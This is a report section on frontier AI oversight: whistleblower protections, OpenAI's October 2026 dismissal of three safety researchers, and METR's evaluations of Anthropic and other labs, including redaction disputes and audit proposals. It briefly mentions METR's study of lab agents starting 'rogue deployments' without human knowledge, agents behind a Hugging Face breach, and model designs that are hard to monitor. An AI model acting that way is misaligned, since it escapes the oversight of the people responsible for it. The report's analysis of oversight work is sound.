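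That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reproduced. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns and that whistleblower laws did not cover risks from conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and independent experts. The signers accepted that companies have legitimate secrets, and they wanted protection for making confidential information public only if the other routes had failed.

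Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the letter's signers, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The objection is fair, because a vague letter could come from people bound by strict confidentiality agreements or from people with nothing specific to report. The letter is therefore poor evidence of any particular danger, although it is good evidence that the agreements discouraged people from speaking.

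### California's protections

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes the legal gap at frontier developers. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them if they report that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause for their belief, but they are protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

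A catastrophic risk under the act involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nothing publicly known about the Hugging Face breach comes near either threshold. An employee who foresaw only that breach would therefore have had to show that OpenAI was breaking some law.

The act protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, to the employee's managers, and to covered colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect disclosures to reporters or outside researchers.

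Developers may not retaliate against an employee for making a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. An employee who sues can ask the court to block the retaliation and can recover legal fees if they win. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof helps the employee considerably, because the developer holds most of the records.

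Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform officers and directors every quarter, excluding any who are accused in the report. This at least gives a board a source of information other than the chief executive.

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it protects too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law excludes contractors, and it excludes an engineer who finds an alarming log while repairing a server unless the engineer's job includes managing such risks. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking. The people SB 53 leaves out are therefore worst off when a danger is grave but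 legal, which is the situation that made a special law necessary.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply the "substantial and specific danger" standard to private AI companies. An employee could report a danger to public health, public safety or national security based only on a reasonable belief, without having to identify a broken law or predict fifty casualties. The bill would protect reports made inside the company or to the government, and would stop employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration. As introduced, it would let a dismissed employee complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement and double back pay.

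In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment also covers contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in late August.

One worry about the federal standard is that informed people disagree enormously about AI risk. If a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a manager puts it at 0.01%, the researcher might call almost any release a substantial danger. But the danger must also be "specific", which should limit this, since a general fear of AI isn't about a particular model or practice. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, add that federal courts have worked with the standard for decades.

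### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

The story seems to have begun a month earlier, when the technology news site The Information published an article about OpenAI's Astra model, describing a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to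 unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

The chats at issue were with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at Redwood Research. *OpenAI: ricercatori licenziati per aver usato Signal?* (Punto Informatico, 2026) gives the fullest account of them. Greenblatt had written an article urging companies not to adopt designs like Astra's. Balesni posted the article on OpenAI's internal message board and sent executives a similar proposal, which he also shared with Greenblatt after getting OpenAI's permission and removing confidential details. METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's request, had brought in Greenblatt to help analyze the agents' logs. Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI, used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI reportedly found that the messages were set to disappear, and suspected that Greenblatt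 had passed details of Astra to The Information.

The three published their reply on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the committee that can halt a release.

| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason for the dismissals** | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust | A pretext for punishing people who spoke up about safety or worked with outsiders |
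| **Korbak** | No specific public charge | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
| **Balesni** | No specific public charge | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups; he says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details |
| **Wang** | No specific public charge | She accidentally opened an executive's email, through access that IT had failed to remove, and told the executive within minutes |
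| **Astra leak** | Reportedly suspects that the details came through Greenblatt | They were not the source and do not know who was |

Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang acknowledges opening the email. They dispute whether anyone shared information that the rules protected, what those rules were at the time, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed others for the same conduct. Greenblatt denies receiving sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni, or giving any to The Information.

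OpenAI's statements are not entirely consistent. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. However, it told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). This suggests that the work was at least part of the reason for the dismissals. METR declined to comment to NPR.

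OpenAI also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The leader also strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to admit outside auditors as promised, keep models' reasoning readable, and tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety groups.

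*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. It notes that only two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But a company can sincerely want evaluators to have access and still insist that its staff use recorded channels. If that was OpenAI's objection, it could easily have put it in writing. Employers often avoid discussing dismissals in public because of privacy and possible lawsuits, but that does not explain why Korbak received nothing in writing.

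### Retaliation or ordinary discipline?

Safety researchers handle some of a lab's most sensitive information, and many talk to outsiders as part of their work, so a lab that enforced its secrecy rules fairly would catch them more often than most other staff. But the rules are also broad enough that many employees have broken them at some point. A lab that wanted to remove a critic would therefore probably cite the same rules, and its statement would be much the same as that of a lab enforcing them fairly.

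OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024, it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner said that the document was a harmless brainstorming memo, and that he was dismissed rather than warned because of a separate memo about weak security. In January 2026, the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

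Three disputes at OpenAI should raise suspicion a little. They would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew how many people the company dismissed for similar conduct without any dispute, but those cases rarely reach the news.

Several records could do much more to settle the October case:

- **The rules in force at the time.** The three say that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". Dated versions would show whether OpenAI had banned disappearing messages before the chats took place.
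- **The treatment of other employees.** If forty people had used such messages with outsiders and OpenAI dismissed only the two who campaigned for readable reasoning, retaliation would be the likelier explanation. If it dismissed all forty, ordinary discipline would be.
- **The start of the investigation.** The phone checks reportedly came after the article about Astra, which fits a genuine search for a leak. An earlier file on any of the three would point the other way.
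- **Permissions.** Balesni's messages to managers should show what they approved.
- **Computer logs.** Wang's account is the easiest to check, because her requests to IT and the time she reported the email should both have left records.

People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also to protect legitimate conversations from hackers. Whatever the reason for using them here, the disappearing messages removed a record that could have proved OpenAI's case or cleared the researchers.

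OpenAI's safety committee or a court could ask for all of these records. SB 53 might not help the researchers much, though. Their jobs probably qualified them for protection, but the act would not protect what they told Greenblatt or METR. They would have to show that a protected report, such as a warning to their own managers about a catastrophic risk, contributed to their dismissal. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal, and the public would learn far more from specific answers than from another statement about trust.

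### Resignations and open letters

People who resign do not have to prove that the company wronged them, and they are often freer to speak. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that the company should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Miles Brundage, who left that October, complained of growing limits on what he could publish. According to Fortune (2024), he also hoped to be more persuasive from outside, since people often dismiss warnings from within the industry as hype.

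The number of resignations proves little. A lab with 5,000 employees and 10% annual turnover loses 500 people a year. If one in fifty of them is alarmed enough to say so publicly, the public will hear ten warnings a year even if nothing at the lab has changed. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had quit publicly within about a week of each other in February. A cluster like that deserves attention, but it could reflect a common cause or a coincidence.

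A resignation may not be about the lab the person left. The breach at Hugging Face contributed to one researcher's decision to resign from Anthropic, although OpenAI's agents were responsible. Colleagues can also misread each other's motives. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected other departing OpenAI staff shared his view that the company was not ready for the AI it was close to building, but he could not speak for all of them.

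The most worried employees have the strongest reason to leave, so former employees are not a representative sample of staff. Some have a grievance, and some are about to start an organization that depends on public concern. Equity usually discourages warnings, because a former employee who still owns shares loses money if a warning damages the company. A warning from a shareholder is therefore more credible than the same words from someone who has joined a competitor. Silence from the thousands who stay is weak reassurance, because their shares and jobs depend on the company.

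The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* avoids some of these problems, because its 1,171 signers were working at AI companies when they signed. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, counts 394 of them at OpenAI, about a third of the total. The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI extends well beyond a few dissidents. The staff fears that Mills reported in November also support this, though they may come from the same people who signed the letter.

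But the letter asked governments to help every company slow down. Someone could sign it while believing that their own employer was the most careful in the industry, so the letter is poor evidence that any particular lab is hiding something. Signing it also carried fairly little risk, because many people signed together. As far as is publicly known, nearly all of OpenAI's signers kept their jobs. This supports OpenAI's claim that it does not fire people merely for voicing concern, but it doesn't show how the company treats someone who takes a specific problem to an outsider.

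An individual warning deserves the most weight when it is specific, predates any dispute with the employer, and could be proved wrong by later events. The reported warning about poor monitoring at OpenAI meets all three conditions and was more useful than a letter with a thousand signatures would have been, but the public heard about it only after the breach.

### Reporting a danger without spilling secrets

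Labs have good reasons to control what their employees disclose. A leak can help attackers evade monitors or give a competitor a valuable model design. Labs also face a risk of spying. In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. Leaks can also set back safety work. Korbak and colleagues say the article about Astra undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that people cannot monitor.

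A good reporting system should bring a warning to someone who can act on it while revealing as little as possible to everyone else. An employee who is unsure whether a test result is alarming could first ask independent experts anonymously. For example, the employee might ask how worrying it would be if a monitor missed 30% of planted errors, without naming the lab or describing the monitor. The experts could prevent a false alarm or confirm that the worry is justified. But they would hear only one side, and on a small team even a general question could reveal who asked it.

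An employee can ask a lawyer outside the company which disclosures the law protects before making one, and these conversations are normally confidential. This advice is especially important under SB 53, which protects an employee who reports to the attorney general but not one who sends the same facts to a researcher. Most lawyers can't judge whether a model is dangerous. Good lawyers are also expensive, so an independent fund to pay for advice would make this option more realistic.

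A protected channel to a regulator is the most powerful of these arrangements. A regulator can keep trade secrets confidential, demand the underlying records and compare one lab with another. An unfounded report would also do much less damage there than in a newspaper. But the regulator needs the authority to act and staff who understand the evidence. If the dangerous conduct is legal, an attorney general may have little power to act on a report. The public might also never learn of the report unless the regulator published at least how many warnings it received and what it did about them.

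Publishing internal policies would take less effort, and labs could do it immediately. A lab could state which outside groups its staff may contact, which channels they must use, who can give permission and how an employee can appeal, without revealing anything about its models. This would protect careful employees from rules that change after the fact, and the lab from unfair accusations when somebody does break the rules. OpenAI says it agrees with the three researchers that employees need such clarity, so outsiders can check whether it publishes the rules.

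None of these channels would help much if the person receiving the warning could ignore it, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did. A report to a regulator has an advantage here, even if the employee has seen only part of the problem, because the employee can name a particular test, log or decision that someone with access to the lab can then ask to see.

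## Can outside evaluators check what a lab says?

When an employee reports a suspicious log, someone who does not answer to the lab's executives has to be able to open it. A few outsiders, called embedded evaluators, now can, because they work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Most evaluators still get much less access. How far the public can rely on evaluators' verdicts depends on what the lab lets them see and publish.

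### Testing a model, reviewing a report, assessing a company

To test a model, an evaluator needs to use it before release, preferably with its written reasoning visible. METR (2026) had ten business days of such access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and ran a few tests, including one of open-ended research. But it relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. Testing can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it reveals little about how many copies the lab runs internally or who watches them.

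The lab may also influence how an evaluator's findings are worded. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model at tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic published this summary in its system card and could edit it, though METR approved the final text.

To review a lab's risk report, an evaluator needs the unredacted version and the evidence behind it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

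In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the criticism apparently had some effect.

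Reviewers can easily miss what a lab leaves out. The February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither. The right to veto matters even if a lab never uses it, because the public would probably not hear about a blocked review.

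Assessing the company itself requires the most access. The evaluator needs to examine models the lab may never release, records of how it monitors its agents, and figures on computing power, and to interview staff who can explain what the records mean. A model that looks safe can still be dangerous if the lab gives it wide permissions and reads few of its transcripts.

### Four labs and a right to leave quietly

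METR made the first attempt to assess several frontier labs in this way, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR published the results in May. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing.

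METR investigated whether a lab's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organized the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

The pilot's terms were better than those of most earlier work. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. No company had the right to approve the public report, though METR sent all four a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

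But the companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, which is a more serious weakness than the redactions. If a lab had withdrawn after seeing an alarming private report, the public would have read about the remaining labs without knowing that another had taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened. But the absence of a terrible published result isn't evidence that no lab had one, since a lab with a terrible result would have had the strongest reason to withdraw.

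METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend, but one that wants to be invited back may hold unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although someone deciding which lab to trust needs them.

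METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators are this open about their compromises. Outsiders know about most of these problems only because METR disclosed them.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Later in the year, METR studied a single company in much more depth. From August 12 to October 29, its staff examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

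Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens (the units in which labs meter use of their models), which METR used mostly for data analysis. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from any company for its work.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each had become available to most employees, which outsiders cannot work out from public launches. METR depended on the accuracy of Anthropic's records because it did not try the unreleased models, and it had not asked to.

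METR published its findings on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The public could check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose where a redaction had affected them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing. But some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

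### What "twice as fast" measures

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the best scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times.

This interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. It accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models to include. The estimate also ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

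Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make its later progress look more impressive. If its normal rate was 12 points a year rather than 10, the same 19 points would be only a 1.6-fold acceleration. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. The difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

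The newest unreleased models stayed on the faster trend, so the speed-up is less likely to be a single lucky jump. METR also drew on the evidence it could not publish when it estimated "around twice". The evidence that progress has sped up therefore looks fairly strong, though the exact multiple is less certain.

Measuring how much of the acceleration comes from AI is harder still. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff now tried many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work,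 which METR treated as very loose evidence. Such gains may not speed up research by the same amount, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait a week for computing power, and may turn out to be a bad idea.

Benchmark tasks also tend to have a clear specification and a gradable result. Choosing which problem a lab should work on next has neither, so a model could double its rate of progress on the index without improving nearly as fast at running a research program.

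### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In August, Anthropic published a risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered. The report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic had shown METR a private version of the report, in which it expressed less confidence than in the public one. Brinsa describes the private version's central estimate of the acceleration as just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from a leading indicator in that version. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the acceleration as roughly two rather than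 below two.

METR also drew on the private version in its companion review and suspected that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but says colleagues did the assessment, went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already reached the "dramatic acceleration" it told investors might come soon.

Was the public version misleading? The sentence was true as a statement of Anthropic's best guess, and the company had a reason to think the guess was on the high side. METR's later figures do not clearly contradict it either. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. (The true effect would be somewhat larger, because Anthropic's staff already used some AI in the earlier period.)

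But nobody can measure research speed to within a few percent, so 1.97 is too close to two to show which side the true value is on. Anthropic knew this, but told the public only that the value was below two. Someone who read the public report would have concluded that the company was well short of doubling its research speed.

This is decent evidence that Anthropic makes uncertain results sound more reassuring than they are, but it does little to show anything worse. Many honest organizations drop caveats when they summarize a long document, and a company determined to deceive would be unlikely to give METR the version that revealed the difference or let it publish the comparison.

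No outsider could have found this gap in public records, because the public sentence was not false. Exposing it took someone who had both versions, the figures behind them and permission to describe the difference. Even then, almost twelve weeks passed between Benzinga's article and METR's review. In that time, a lab working at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in more than five months.

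### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

Anthropic told METR it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

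The reason for the redactions has some force, because if AI is accelerating dangerously, a detailed account of how Anthropic achieved this could make the problem worse. But the same details are worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, and a lab that only wanted to protect its lead would offer the same explanation. Critics regret the redaction of the bottleneck analysis, because it would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He gives Anthropic credit for the access and wants Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

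In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, requested METR's full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

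Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted the case against publishing the report but pointed out that it did not rule out showing the report to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne makes the stronger argument. The risk of informing rivals is a reason to limit who reads the report, but a parliamentary committee is not a rival. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, though White's letter does not mention them. If Anthropic does not trust the committee, it could show the evidence to a second group of evaluators, who could say publicly whether they would have reached METR's conclusions. Anthropic already plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have.

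### What the labs' contracts allow

Anthropic set out new terms on October 15, in "An update on independent evaluators". Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. The company compares this arrangement to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

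OpenAI followed a month later with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

| Engagement | What the evaluators could see | What the lab could do about publication |
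|---|---|---|
| **Test of Claude Mythos 5.2** | The model, and some information from Anthropic | Edit the summary, subject to METR's approval of the final text |
| **Review of Anthropic's August section on misalignment** | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact |
| **METR's pilot with four labs** | Internal models and non-public information | Redact, or leave silently, but not veto |
| **METR's assessment of Anthropic** | Internal records and about fifteen interviews | Redact any non-public information |
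| **Anthropic's terms from October** | Much of what employees see, for six METR staff | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
| **OpenAI's terms from November** | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic gives one group unusually deep access, while OpenAI gives four groups a defined task each. Deep access makes it easier to notice something nobody thought to ask about. Several groups are harder to win over or wear down, and they can disagree with one another in public. But a lab that knows where its problems are can agree to a scope that avoids them.

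Three weeks after Anthropic used the word "narrow" in its new terms, METR reported that most of its best evidence was missing. This does not prove that Anthropic broke those terms, because METR's assessment had begun in August under a right to redact any non-public information. Outsiders can judge Anthropic's promise by whether the next report has fewer gaps.

A delay can do as much harm as a redaction if a model is already running inside the lab. A fixed limit on delays of, say, 30 days would be much better than a right to keep asking. Payment is less of a concern at METR, which takes no money from either company, than it would be at an evaluator that depended on AI companies for income.

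Either lab could presumably also end an arrangement it entered voluntarily. An evaluator should therefore have the right to say publicly that it has left, and why. That would remove the main weakness of METR's pilot, because a lab could not secretly dismiss its evaluators after a bad finding.

Access has a drawback for the evaluator as well. In September, Transluce used public records to expose the activities of OpenAI's agents, without a contract. It will learn far more with inside access, but it must now let OpenAI redact what it learns that way. The public is better served if some investigators never sign such an agreement.

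### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

In a comment on METR's online summary of its pilot, one reader objected that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". A lab that dislikes a report can decline to take part in the next one, but an evaluator that no frontier lab will admit has little to evaluate. This imbalance can influence an evaluator even if nobody at the lab makes a threat, and METR's account of the claims it held back suggests that it influenced METR.

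The published findings may also be the ones the lab finds acceptable. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a headline about progress at twice the old speed would have delighted many investors, even if it alarmed people who worry about AI. Anthropic's chief executive had been arguing since September that AI was speeding up its own development, so the main conclusion supported his case.

METR's record is fairly good evidence that outside evaluators can check what a lab says. It rejected the evidence in Anthropic's February report, and in November it said that the company might have crossed a warning threshold, although Anthropic's own report had been more reassuring. METR does not depend on the labs for money, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It also does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result, since Mowshowitz notes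 with some surprise that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Labs also need evaluators more than the objection allows. A company that asks the public to trust it, and asks governments to pace the whole industry, gains a lot when a credible outsider confirms its figures. It would lose much of that benefit if METR quit and publicly explained why. This gives METR leverage only if it is able and willing to quit publicly, and its willingness has not been tested.

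METR has said in the past that it does not claim to audit companies or hold them to account, and its work should be judged accordingly. That work is a useful check on what Anthropic says but a weak check on what the company does, because METR cannot demand a document, delay a training run or make anyone act on its findings. METR also depends on employees speaking frankly, and they may be less willing to do so since OpenAI dismissed METR's contact there.

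### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

Many outside evaluators want their work to become more like a profession. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as rigorous verification of a lab's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also compare the lab's practices with the lab's own policies, the law and industry best practice.

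Some proponents of outside audits want them to cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. The audits would address misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would have access to the internals of models, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power. Governance records and data on computing power would have been very useful in the dispute over OpenAI's 2023 promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment.

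Because audits differ so much in depth, the proposal grades them by "AI Assurance Levels":

- **Level 1** is the best of what evaluators were doing when the proposal appeared in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI generally.
- **Level 2** involves more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a view of the whole organization. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading labs.
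- **Levels 3 and 4** take progressively less for granted. At level 4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, either technically or organizationally.

METR's assessment of Anthropic came closer to the access that level 2 requires than the January baseline did, but it covered one question, not the whole company. It was also far from level 4. To rule out deception, METR would have needed to know that Anthropic's records were complete, with no undisclosed training runs or logs, which no number of interviews can establish.

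The levels help readers avoid the common mistake of treating every outside review as equally reassuring. "An independent evaluator looked at our model" could describe ten days with an interface or eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. For example, METR's data on Anthropic ended in October, so they provide little evidence about whatever the lab trains next.

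Full reports would go to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. This would answer part of Byrne's complaint. It would also help directors, who otherwise learn about risks mainly from the executives they supervise.

Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if governments adopted it. They acknowledge the main danger, which is that auditing becomes a formality. A lab might then respond to any concern by pointing to its certificate, leaving the public worse off than if the lab had none.

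### Who pays, who appoints and who can compel

Financial auditing shows how payment can discourage an evaluator from objecting. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that concealed enormous debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. If Andersen had objected, it would have risked losing both sources of income.

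Listed companies still pay their auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires independent directors to hire the auditor and bars the auditor from selling the client many other services. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can bar them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and experiments with other ways to pay auditors.

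METR avoids the problem of fees by not charging labs. But donations may not be enough to fund deep audits of every frontier lab every year, and labs still choose their evaluators. Suppose that each of four evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous lab, and that their errors are independent. If the lab can try them in turn and publish only the result it likes, it has a 59% chance of finding one who will clear it. Standard contracts that prohibit ending an evaluation without disclosing it would prevent this. A public body that assigned evaluators to labs would remove the labs' choice, although it would need to know which evaluators were good.

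Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners fairly describes the daily work. Examiners work inside large American banks for years and see much of what employees see. But they are there because the law requires it. A bank cannot refuse them a document, redact their findings or ask them to leave, and it pays for much of its supervision through compulsory fees that do not depend on what the examiners find. METR's staff have none of this authority, and a commitment like the one in the White House accord does not grant it.

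Bank supervision has weaknesses of its own. Examiners report to their agency, usually in confidence, so the public learns less about a troubled bank than METR was able to publish about Anthropic. Examiners can also be too slow. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve examiners, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve admitted in a review that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found.

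## What can governments make a lab disclose or stop?

A government can make a lab such as Anthropic hand over a document or delay a training run if a law gives it the power, whereas an outside evaluator such as METR cannot. Most of the laws that apply to frontier labs give governments much less power than that.

### Four powers

A government might have any of four powers over a lab:

- **Requiring publication.** The lab must tell the public something, such as how it assesses catastrophic risk. But the lab chooses the words, and readers can check few of them.
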